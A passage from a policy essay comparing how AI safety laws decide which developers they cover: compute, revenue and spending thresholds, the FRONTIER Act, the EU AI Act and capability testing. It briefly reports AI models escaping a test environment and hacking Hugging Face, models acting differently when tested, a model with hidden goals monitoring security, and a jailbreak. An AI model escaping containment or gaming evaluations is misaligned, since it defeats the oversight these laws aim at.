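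Compute does well on the first two questions and less well on the third, but its connection to the purpose is indirect, because legislators who worry about catastrophe are using training compute as a substitute for danger. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold should not be used alone. If lawmakers use one at all, it may work best as an inexpensive first filter to identify developers for closer review.

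SB 53 follows this advice only in part. The legislature praised the report in its findings and added a second test, but that test is revenue, a company-wide measure of the kind the report warns against. The full duties apply without any further assessment of what the model can do. The EU's system is closer to the report's advice, because a developer can argue that a model above 10^25 FLOP is less capable than the most advanced models. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results and the number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to models that the threshold misses.

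Assessing models more closely is more accurate, but it requires officials to make the judgements that a compute threshold avoids. A developer at 5 × 10^25 FLOP knows that SB 53 does not cover its model. Under the EU's rules, the same developer has to persuade the Commission that its model should be exempt, and even a developer at 5 × 10^24 cannot be sure of exemption. This uncertainty is tolerable because the EU publishes its criteria, whereas the standards behind the American interventions of June 2026 were secret.

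### Updating the threshold

California's legislature expected the definitions in SB 53 to become outdated. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust them, but legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology, according to the California Assembly. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

The California Department of Technology must consider whether "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier, whether "frontier developer" still describes companies at the frontier, and whether "large frontier developer" still describes well-resourced ones. It must prefer definitions that let a developer know its status early, that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. These criteria are close to the California Report's three questions. The department must also consult academics, companies,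 open-source developers and public bodies. It accepted comments until the start of June 2026, and no recommendations are known to have appeared by early December.

These instructions lean towards a definition that changes over time, so the department could reasonably recommend a threshold above 10^26. A higher threshold would keep the group of covered developers small, but it would fit poorly with the legislature's finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks. It would also exempt some developers just as algorithmic progress makes their models more capable.

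The department can only recommend a new definition. The legislature would have to adopt it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes, and could ignore the report. Even if California changed its definition promptly, the New York and Illinois laws would still use 10^26, so a developer could fall outside the law in California but remain covered in the other two states. To limit such conflicts, SB 53 directs the department to align with any federal definition that suits the act's purposes. The dispute over whether a federal bill should use 10^25 could therefore also affect California.

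In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a binding rule that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. This is faster than passing a new statute. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The Center for Data Innovation wants the US Congress to go further by having a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

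California's slower method keeps the decision with elected legislators, which addresses some of Justice Jackson's concern about accountability. But legislators who change the number will know which companies the change adds or removes. In the Planned Parenthood case, Judge Talwani treated repeated changes to a dollar threshold as evidence that Congress was aiming at one organisation. California's legislature can reduce the risk of a similar finding by acting on a published recommendation that applies stated criteria, and by setting the new figure before developers begin the training runs it will cover.

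The choice of method will matter more if the duties become heavier. On 18 November 2026 the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). An inaccurate threshold does little harm when the main duty is to publish documents. If companies have to meet safety standards before they release a model, mistakes about who is covered become more expensive for the company or more dangerous for the public.

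## What changes when the trigger is a firm's revenue or spending?

If lawmakers impose heavier duties, they could avoid some of the errors of a compute threshold by basing those duties on the company instead of the model. An entity threshold depends on a feature of the firm, such as its yearly revenue or research spending. The three state laws already contain one, the $500 million revenue test, but they apply it only to developers that have passed the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the test of the firm should come first. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the Trump White House, and Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale.

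### The case for regulating the developer

The argument for a trigger based on a firm's revenue or spending starts with dangers that no test of a single model would reveal. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such failures. None of these dangers depends on how much compute the company used to train its models.

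Several models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a developer has a very capable model that can carry out long tasks by itself but was trained without dangerous biological data, and a much weaker model that was trained with it. A compute threshold might cover the first model and miss the second, though the serious risk comes from combining them. Hundreds of small models working together raise a similar problem, as does a model with hidden bad goals that is used to train later models or monitor the developer's own security.

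Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI regulation with the regulation of drugs and banks. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, because what a drugmaker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug riskier. A failure inside a bank can suddenly make a sound product risky, so regulators supervise the bank. In their view, AI developers look more like banks, since they keep changing systems that millions of people already use and attackers keep finding new ways to break into them.

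This is a good argument for duties that cover the whole company but a weaker one for changing the threshold, because a law can choose firms by compute and still regulate how they behave. SB 53 does roughly that by requiring safety frameworks to address security and internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this combination could be a sensible intermediate step.

They prefer a spending threshold for separate reasons. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A high figure spares start-ups and lets a small regulator concentrate on a few firms. A spending test also avoids the questions that SB 53 leaves open about failed experiments and artificial training data. Models that kept learning after release would raise a harder question, because a law might then have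 to count all the compute used to run them. A spending test counts the money in every case, provided the company spent it on research.

But a spending test raises its own accounting questions. The sample clause applies to work on models with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company and its regulator could disagree about whose salaries count. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the models do, so legislators would seldom need to adjust the figure. They are probably right about the largest firms, but newcomers can arrive quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by February 2025 it had trained Grok 3 using well over 10^26 FLOP.

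Ball and Ramakrishnan concede two weaknesses. The first is that a developer could split its spending among several companies to keep each one below the threshold. They reply that courts already look through such arrangements in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. The second, which they find harder to answer, is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, in which case a spending test would miss many of the developers that mattered. They would still want special rules for the leading firms even then, but admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else.

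### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, takes up part of this idea. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a longer draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which defined large developers by annual revenue of more than $500 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The new bill relies mainly on spending. New York moved from spending to revenue in March, when it replaced a compute-cost test with its revenue test. The text published by the New York State Senate had set the compute-cost test at $100 million per model.

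The U.S. House of Representatives' July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold and adds two tiers above it. A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending figure to enter a tier. The table compares these tiers with California's test.

| | SB 53, large developer | FRONTIER Act, large developer | FRONTIER Act, very large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Over $500 million | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
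| AI development spending | No test | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Period | Previous calendar year | Previous 36 months, rechecked monthly | Previous 36 months, rechecked monthly |
| Main added duties | Published safety framework; risk summaries | Published safety framework; yearly audit; registration | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

All the figures include affiliates. Because the federal figures cover three years, the $50 million revenue floor averages about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's. The $1 billion in spending averages about $333 million a year, a third of what Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested.

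The bill counts money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company treats it in its accounts. It does not list the cost of running AI to answer customers' questions, which is a large expense for a popular product. Because security and evaluation count, a developer spending just under $1 billion could stay below the threshold by cutting its safety testing. The effect would be small, but Congress could remove it by excluding those costs.

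A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithms and hardware, which let a developer build a more dangerous model for the same money. Those advances are a reason to lower the thresholds, which only Congress could do.

The bill has not reached a vote. It went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan 2026, *US HB9925*). In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, was pressing for a committee session in September and for new rules on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 4 December Trahan had produced a revised version, which Obernolte had not formally joined, and the bill had two rivals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR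 Act (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse.

The revision also changes the bill's effect on state law. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers about catastrophic risk, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind it covered. The revised bill does not override stronger state laws, so a developer might have to check itself against both kinds of test.

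### Where revenue picks the wrong firms

The California Report doubted that a company's size indicates much about the danger of its models. Revenue can be a poor measure even of which companies can afford to comply. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 to build a superhuman AI before selling anything else, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025. No public evidence shows that it has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. If it did so without selling a product, it would escape SB 53's full duties despite having more money to pay for them than many firms with $500 million in sales.

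The spending test in the FRONTIER Act would not fully solve this problem, because a developer must also have more than $50 million in revenue to fall into either upper tier. A laboratory with no sales could spend $5 billion and remain outside both. Interest might bring it in, since a balance of $3 billion at 4% earns $120 million a year. The bill does not define "gross revenues", so a court might have to decide whether interest counts. As a partial remedy, the bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order against a frontier developer of any size whose model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

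The opposite mistake is to cover a company that is rich but has an unremarkable model. On the earlier assumptions, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million Nvidia H100-hours, or roughly $140 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. An oil company or a bank could afford that as an experiment. Aramco has already trained a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25. If it passed 10^26 in 2028, its oil revenue would meet California's revenue test, even though its model might be far behind the frontier by then.

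The federal spending test works better here, since one such run would cost well under $1 billion. But the bill counts spending on any kind of AI, so a carmaker that had put $1 billion into self-driving software would become a large frontier developer as soon as it started training one frontier model.

Foreign developers can fall below a revenue threshold even when their models are available everywhere. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that publish model weights, had revenue of roughly $44 million and $31 million in 2024. If either trained a model above 10^26 FLOP while its revenue was that low, Californians could download the model, but the state would not require anyone to have a safety framework for it. An American company that lightly adapted the model would probably be exempt too. For now, most Chinese developers are probably exempt because of the compute threshold rather than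 the revenue threshold. A spending test would not necessarily cover them, since several train good models cheaply.

### Affiliates and the one-year lag

Counting affiliates corrects some of these errors. xAI's own sales were small when it released Grok 3, but Musk also controlled the social network X and the rocket company SpaceX, whose revenue was far above $500 million. Under SB 53's definition, all of that revenue would have counted towards xAI's total. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, so the fund's income could count towards DeepSeek's total too.

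The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate seems to contain a mistake. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary", so read literally it would include a grandparent company but not a parent that owns the laboratory directly. A judge might well read the clause to cover direct parents too, but Congress could fix the wording by adding "directly", which many statutes include.

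Another gap comes from timing, because SB 53 uses the previous year's revenue. A company that passes $500 million in February does not owe the full duties until the following January. Had SB 53 been in force in 2025, Anthropic would probably have been exempt from the full duties all year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said its annual revenue rate grew about tenfold in 2024, from roughly $100 million to $1 billion. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those figures would have brought in about $390 million over the year, which is below the threshold. Yet Anthropic's annual rate passed $5 billion in August 2025, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate puts Claude Opus 4, released that May, above 10^26 FLOP. The public would have lost little in this case, because Anthropic had published its own safety framework in 2023.

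The federal test would have worked faster. Anthropic had almost certainly spent $1 billion by the start of 2025, and officials would have checked the total every month. With a 36-month window, however, a developer that stopped AI work altogether could remain in its tier for up to three years.

### The cliff at $500 million

A threshold creates a cliff when crossing it brings a sudden cost. Suppose a law costs every covered developer $5 million a year, whatever its size, and two developers each keep 10% of their revenue as profit before that cost. The figures are invented to show the mechanism:

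| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $490 million | $510 million |
| Profit before compliance | $49 million | $51 million |
| Compliance cost | None | $5 million |
| Profit after compliance | $49 million | $46 million |

Firm B sells $20 million more and ends up $3 million worse off. It would earn more by turning away $10 million in sales, because at exactly $500 million it would be exempt and keep $50 million. To earn that much after compliance it needs revenue of $550 million, so anywhere between $500 million and $550 million it earns less than it would by staying at $500 million.

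The size of that band depends on the cost of compliance. If compliance costs $1 million, the band ends at $510 million. SB 53's duties are light enough that its cliff is probably closer to the smaller figure, though nobody has published a reliable estimate. Independent audits, which Illinois will require from 2028, make the cliff larger. The FRONTIER Act spreads its costs over tiers, which replaces one large cliff with smaller ones, but its penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day could make the first tier expensive for a careless firm.

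### What happened at 50 employees in France

The best-known evidence that companies respond to cliffs comes from France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees. A firm of that size must, for example, set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and draw up a plan to help workers if it dismisses ten or more for economic reasons.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) finds far more French firms with 49 employees than with 50 in data from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms should not drop that sharply by chance, so the paper uses the drop to estimate what the rules that begin at 50 employees cost firms. In its model, better-run firms grow larger, and each firm decides whether growing past 49 employees is worth the burden. The estimated cost is the one that best reproduces the actual distribution of firm sizes, including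 the excess of firms just below the threshold and the shortage above it.

The estimated burden of the rules was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. The loss to the economy was about 3.4% of GDP if wages could not fall easily, and 0.9% if they could. Workers lost most, while small firms gained because they escaped the rules and could hire at lower wages. The bunching of firms at 49 employees is observed directly, but the estimates of national loss depend heavily on the model's assumptions about how French wages and firms adjust.

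The bunching may also reflect misreporting. In 2022 Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues compared the headcounts that firms reported in their tax returns with records built from individual workers' jobs. The spike at 49 employees was much weaker in the job records. They concluded that many firms had understated their size rather than stopped hiring. If so, the rules held back growth less than Garicano and his co-authors estimated, and part of the lesson for AI laws is that it matters who checks the figures firms report.

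Frontier developers are less likely to bunch than French manufacturers. A small factory can stay at 49 workers for years at little cost, but an AI company whose revenue triples each year passes quickly through the range where it might bunch. If that range runs from $500 million to $550 million, the chance that any of the company's annual totals falls inside it is only about 9%. Investors also value these companies for their growth, so holding revenue flat to save $5 million would lose them far more than that. A slower-growing developer near the threshold might hold its revenue down, but the threshold would matter to it only if it had also trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

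A company can shift the timing of its revenue more easily than it can limit its growth. Under SB 53, a company heading for $505 million in revenue could arrange for a few contracts to start in January instead of December and avoid the full duties for a year. The FRONTIER Act makes this less rewarding, because delaying by a month postpones coverage by only about a month. But companies control their spending more easily than their sales, so they might watch the $1 billion spending threshold more closely than they would a revenue threshold.

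### Easier to justify, easier to aim

A revenue threshold is easy to defend under the lenient equal protection test, because firms' ability to pay is reason enough for the distinction, even if some rich laboratories are not covered. A threshold based on AI spending has a second justification, since developers that spend more can usually train more capable models, which may pose greater risks. If a court reviewed a publication duty more strictly because it compelled speech, this link to risk would help the government more than revenue would.

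Revenue and spending tests also make it easier to target particular companies. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so a legislator who votes for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP cannot be certain who has crossed it. Listed companies publish their revenue every quarter, and journalists report the finances of the rest. Drafters can therefore set a financial threshold that falls between two known firms, and a challenger can show which firm each amendment added or removed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet very probably meet the FRONTIER Act's highest test, and few others could. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, meant his "handful of companies" remark as praise for the bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

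Even so, an attainder claim against the bill would probably fail for the same reasons as one against SB 53, and the 36-month window makes it easier for firms to leave the class. The change from revenue to spending between June and July also has an obvious innocent explanation, since research spending is closer to what the bill regulates. A later amendment that changed a threshold just enough to include or exclude one company would be harder to explain, especially if its sponsors had discussed that company by name.

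## Can a rule be tied to dangerous capability itself?

Legislators want to cover models that could help someone cause a catastrophe, but compute, revenue and spending are only substitutes for that ability. A capability threshold does measure it, because it depends on what a model can do in tests. Suppose a law covered every model that could guide a person with no training in chemistry through making a nerve agent. It would apply to a small, cheap model with that ability and leave out a huge model without it. The law would therefore cover almost exactly the models that justify it.

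Tying a rule to dangerous capability would help the government defend it in court. In *United States v. Brown*, Chief Justice Warren objected that Congress had treated party membership as proof of danger, whereas a capability test examines the particular model for danger. The rule would also cover a company with $400 million in revenue if its model were as capable as a larger firm's, so a state would not have to justify exempting that company.

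A rule tied to dangerous capability is hard to write because it must specify which abilities count and how to measure them. Among the frontier laws now in force, the EU's AI Act comes closest to such a rule.

### How the EU classifies models

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a rough test for the lower tier, which a model meets if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech would normally fall outside the tier because it does one thing. Developers in this tier must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

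The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". Their developers must also evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A model enters the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. So the act compares a model with its rivals, as in the first of Toner and Fist's two definitions of the frontier, without directly assessing whether it is dangerous. On a literal reading, a model leaves the upper tier once more capable ones appear.

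At first, nobody has to measure capability to apply the rule. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer may know this before training ends, according to DATUREX's *Recital 112*, which reproduces part of the act's preamble.

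When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it can argue this because the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, or for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the developer. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. Doubtful cases count against the developer, and even one that expects the Commission to agree needs to prepare to comply.

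### Designation below the line

The Commission can also put a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in the upper tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must consider the factors in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the first three as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the training compute. The others are the types of input and output the model handles, its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, its reach among businesses, and its number of registered users. The act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

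Only the benchmarks and evaluations measure capability directly, and reach serves a different purpose. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study from the Commission's research service, gives the example of bias in a model, which becomes a systemic risk when very many people use it. This reasoning supports regulating some popular models that could never help anyone build a weapon. That may be good policy, but a developer designated because its model is popular could not escape by showing that the model is harmless in the sense that the American laws use.

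A designated developer with new, detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, and every six months after that. It can also challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, as ByteDance and Zalando did under other laws. The Commission must hear the developer before imposing a fine, and procedural rules published on EUR-Lex in 2026 spell out that right. A company in this system has far more protection than Anthropic or OpenAI had in June 2026, although both systems let officials single out one model.

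### What the Commission has done so far

Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. In February 2026 the Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which draws on a report of an internal note. In the same note, work on the criteria for systemic risk, which cover more than compute, had low priority. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April tens of models were about to cross the threshold, and that experts and EU governments had asked for an update to which the Commission had not committed. EU legislators amended other parts of the act in the summer, but the version in force on 27 July still had the 10^25 threshold. No later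 change is known.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The office must therefore have a working idea of who belongs in the upper tier. The act requires the Commission to publish a list of those models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but as of early December 2026 no official list, designation under article 52 or successful rebuttal is known. The Commission did designate ChatGPT in 2026, but as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, which regulates the service, while the AI Act covers the underlying model.

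So far, the EU's capability rule has worked as a compute threshold with an unused appeal procedure. Staffing may keep it that way, because the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times investigation summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Dozens of models are already above the threshold, and a serious rebuttal from even a few developers would take up a good deal of the unit's time.

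The newsletter also reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The act generally exempts testing before release, so it was unclear whether the Commission could do anything about the breach. A rule that depends mainly on sale will miss dangers that arise while a model is still inside the company that built it, wherever the threshold is set and however accurately it measures capability.

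### The trouble with testing for capability

A test of the finished model comes too late to trigger a duty to guard its weights during training. By then the developer has spent the money, and the weights have been on its computers for weeks, where a thief could have copied them. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, another passage of the preamble, people may also understand a model's full range of abilities better once it is on the market. Users write new software around a model and find better ways to prompt it, so a model that failed a test in January may pass the same test in June with no change to its weights.

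Results also depend on how many times the tester tries. Suppose a model can carry out a cyberattack in 5% of independent attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see a failure and report that the model lacks the ability. A tester who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success, since 1 − 0.95^50 is about 0.92. Even if both testers are honest, a statute that covers models "able" to carry out the attack would cover this model or not depending on the testing budget, and a developer that wants to stay outside the law has a reason to keep that budget small. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring an outside tester or a minimum number of attempts, but that minimum would then become part of the threshold.

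They would also need to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on. A model may be capable of explaining how to make a weapon but trained to refuse. It is safer to measure the underlying ability, because safeguards fail, as the jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 showed, and because anyone who downloads an open model can train the refusals away.

A regulator would also have to decide which tests to use. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, suggested combining scores from existing benchmarks into one measure, with examples including graduate-level science questions, hard competition mathematics and short programming tasks. A statistical method called principal component analysis would find the weights that best capture how models differ across the tests. The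 regulator would then compare a model's combined score with that of a chosen reference model.

The method is cheap and anyone can repeat it, which gives developers fair notice, but it has two weaknesses as a legal trigger. First, the regulator has to choose the reference model, and that choice largely determines how many models the rule covers. Many current models would match the best model of 2024, but only a few would match the best model of late 2026. Second, the benchmarks become less useful over time. By 2024 leading models were solving more than 90% of the problems in HumanEval, one of the suggested programming tests, and a test can't distinguish between models once most of them score near the top. Test questions also leak into training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

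General benchmarks measure general ability, and tests of specific dangers are less mature. When Toner and Fist held their workshops in 2023, no agreed set of assessments existed for a law to require, and they thought it premature to write one into legislation. Testing has improved much since, but the Commission still says in its guidelines that it is "not feasible" to list precisely the abilities that make a model general-purpose, which is a simpler question than whether a model is dangerous. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

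A model that produces a working attack in a test is capable of one, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because the tester may have missed something. Capability tests are therefore better at showing that a rule should apply to a model than at showing that it shouldn't. This is a problem for the EU, where developers are most likely to use the tests to argue that a rule shouldn't apply to their models.

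### Letting an agency define the frontier

Because benchmarks become outdated, legislators could leave them out of the statute and have a specialist body maintain them. The usual candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards institute. CAISI tests models and works with some developers voluntarily.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to give CAISI this job and have it consult the private sector. It argues that a definition covering too many models burdens developers whose models pose nothing close to a catastrophic risk, while one covering too few defeats the law's only purpose. It also fears that state definitions will drift apart. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, accepts compute as a workable stand-in for now but similarly wants a federal law that lets officials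 designate models by capability in coordination with CAISI, because only the federal government can set one standard for the whole country.

The obvious objection is that developers would lose advance notice of whether the rule covers them, because that would depend on an agency's discretion. A developer can use its parameter and token counts to calculate whether it is above 10^26 FLOP, but it cannot work out what definition CAISI will adopt next year. Sexton's own memo shows the problem on a small scale. It lists seven models as the frontier in May 2026, including Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4, but gives no score or amount of compute required for inclusion. That does no harm in a memo, but if the list decided who could be fined, Mistral would want to know why it was included and what it would have to do to get off.

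An agency's priorities can also change with the government. CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, but the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and shifted its focus to national security and American competitiveness. A capability definition can also end up depending on a test and a pass mark that officials don't publish, as with the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409.

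An agency can update a definition without surprising anyone, so notice and flexibility conflict less than this suggests. Congress could require CAISI to propose each change publicly, give reasons, and apply the new version only to models whose training begins some months later. Only the test questions would have to stay secret. A developer would still be less certain of its status than under a fixed number, but it could forecast that status and dispute it. Sexton's designations would need more safeguards because they are decisions about particular models. The developer should get a hearing and written reasons, as the supplier does under section 4713.

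The argument that an agency will keep the definition current is weaker than its supporters assume. In 2024 the EU gave the Commission the power to update its definition, but the original figure still applies. An agency can be as slow as a legislature when any change would upset someone.

### Five developers, four tests

To compare the errors, the table applies four tests separately to five invented developers. The compute threshold is the state laws' 10^26 FLOP, and the revenue threshold is their $500 million a year. The spending threshold is the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion over three years, without that bill's separate revenue floor. The last column assumes a perfect test of whether the model could contribute materially to a catastrophe.

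| Developer | Compute | Revenue | Spending on AI | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich incumbent | 2 × 10^27 FLOP: covered | $80 billion: covered | $30 billion: covered | Yes: covered |
| Well-funded laboratory without revenue | 3 × 10^26: covered | None: missed | $2 billion: covered | Yes: covered |
| Maker of a small model derived from a stronger one | 5 × 10^24: missed | $20 million: missed | $30 million: missed | Yes: covered |
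| Foreign open-weight developer | 1.5 × 10^26: covered | $45 million: missed | $600 million: missed | Yes: covered |
| Large retailer with a modest model | 1.2 × 10^26: wrongly covered | $90 billion: wrongly covered | $1.5 billion: wrongly covered | No: exempt |

The laboratory escapes the revenue test because it has nothing to sell yet, although its investors have given it plenty of money for compliance.

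The small model's developer trained it on a stronger model's answers. Another company did the expensive work, so no measure of the developer's own computation or spending captures the ability the model gained, and only testing the model itself can detect it.

The foreign developer pays its staff less, trains efficiently and gives its model away, which keeps both revenue and spending down, but a compute threshold still covers it. Even so, an American state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets there. The EU partly deals with this by requiring most foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU. It also withdraws its exemption for open-source models once a model poses systemic risk.

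The retailer has the opposite problem. It inefficiently trained a model to answer customers' questions and spent most of its $1.5 billion on software that recommends products and plans deliveries. All three numerical tests classify it with the leading AI companies.

Statutes combine these tests, which doesn't necessarily help. SB 53 uses both compute and revenue, so its full duties would cover the incumbent and the retailer but not the other three, and it would classify one of the five correctly. The laboratory and the foreign developer would still have the lighter duties of a frontier developer. These cases were chosen to expose errors, so the error rate in practice is much lower today, when the rich incumbent is by far the most common type among the firms that the state laws bind. The rate will rise if more companies like the other four train large models.

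### Compute first, capability second

The capability column looks perfect only because the table assumes a perfect test. A real test would make mistakes, and it would make more of them if every developer's models had to be tested. Suppose developers release 1,000 small models in a year, of which two are dangerous, and a test catches both but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 22 models, about 20 of them harmless. If the same test were used only on the 50 models with the most training compute, and 20 of those were dangerous, it would flag those 20 and probably at most one harmless model. Expert testing is also expensive, and a compute filter would spare most developers from paying for it.

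A two-stage threshold uses compute to determine who must be tested, and the test results to determine who owes the full duties. With a filter at 10^26 FLOP, the incumbent, the laboratory, the foreign developer and the retailer would all be tested. The first three would then owe the full duties, and the retailer would not. This would get four of the five cases right, compared with one under SB 53. It would miss the small derived model, which would never be tested.

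The compute threshold should also be set differently if it only decides which models get tested. Critics of the EU's figure want it updated because so many models are about to cross it. That makes sense if crossing it triggers the full duties. If crossing it triggers only a test, having many models above the threshold adds testing costs but regulates nobody by mistake. The threshold would need to fall over time, because algorithmic progress would otherwise let equally capable models trained with less compute go untested.

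Even a much lower filter would probably not catch the derived model. The EU's rules help a little, because smaller variants of a general-purpose model also count as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). But that only puts them in the lower tier. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 2 × 10^25, far beyond ordinary fine-tuning. The main safeguard is the Commission's power to designate a model below the line, and nobody has seen it work. A legislature could instead send any model trained mainly on a covered model's answers straight to the second stage. The maker would have notice because it would know how it had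 trained the model, though an outsider would find it hard to prove how the model was trained.

The law must also say what happens while the test is pending. Toner and Fist described a choice between a narrow definition that officials can widen and a broad one from which companies can exempt themselves. The EU chose the broad definition, so the retailer would owe the full duties until the Commission accepted its arguments. If officials had to prove capability first, the laboratory would owe no such duties until they did, which might be after it had released the model.

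Legislators could avoid much of this by splitting the duties. A developer that crossed the compute line would have to notify the regulator, secure the model's weights and have the model tested, because these steps must come before anyone knows how dangerous it is. The costly duties, such as outside audits or conditions on release, would apply only if the test found a dangerous capability. The retailer would then pay for one round of testing and some security, and the laboratory's model would be guarded from the first day of training.

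## Who can bend a threshold that covers so few firms?

Someone has to choose the compute filter, approve the capability tests and decide when to change them. The firms near the line gain or lose most from those decisions, so they have the strongest reason to influence them. Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or regulator shifts toward the interests of the regulated firms or their rivals. Theorists of capture worry that a few regulated firms will have too much political power, whereas Justice Jackson worried that a few regulated people would have too little to defend themselves.

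### Why a few firms organise easily

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often out-lobby large ones. A successful campaign benefits everyone in the group, including members who did nothing, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. The temptation is weaker in a small group, where one member's share of the benefit may exceed the cost of the whole campaign.

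Suppose an amendment to an AI law would save each of five developers $30 million and expose each of 200 million adults to extra risk worth 75 cents. The total gain and the total loss are both $150 million. If a lobbying campaign costs $10 million, any one of the developers would profit by paying for all of it, but no adult would spend an afternoon opposing the amendment to avoid a 75-cent loss. The figures are invented, but the imbalance is typical of rules that cover few firms.

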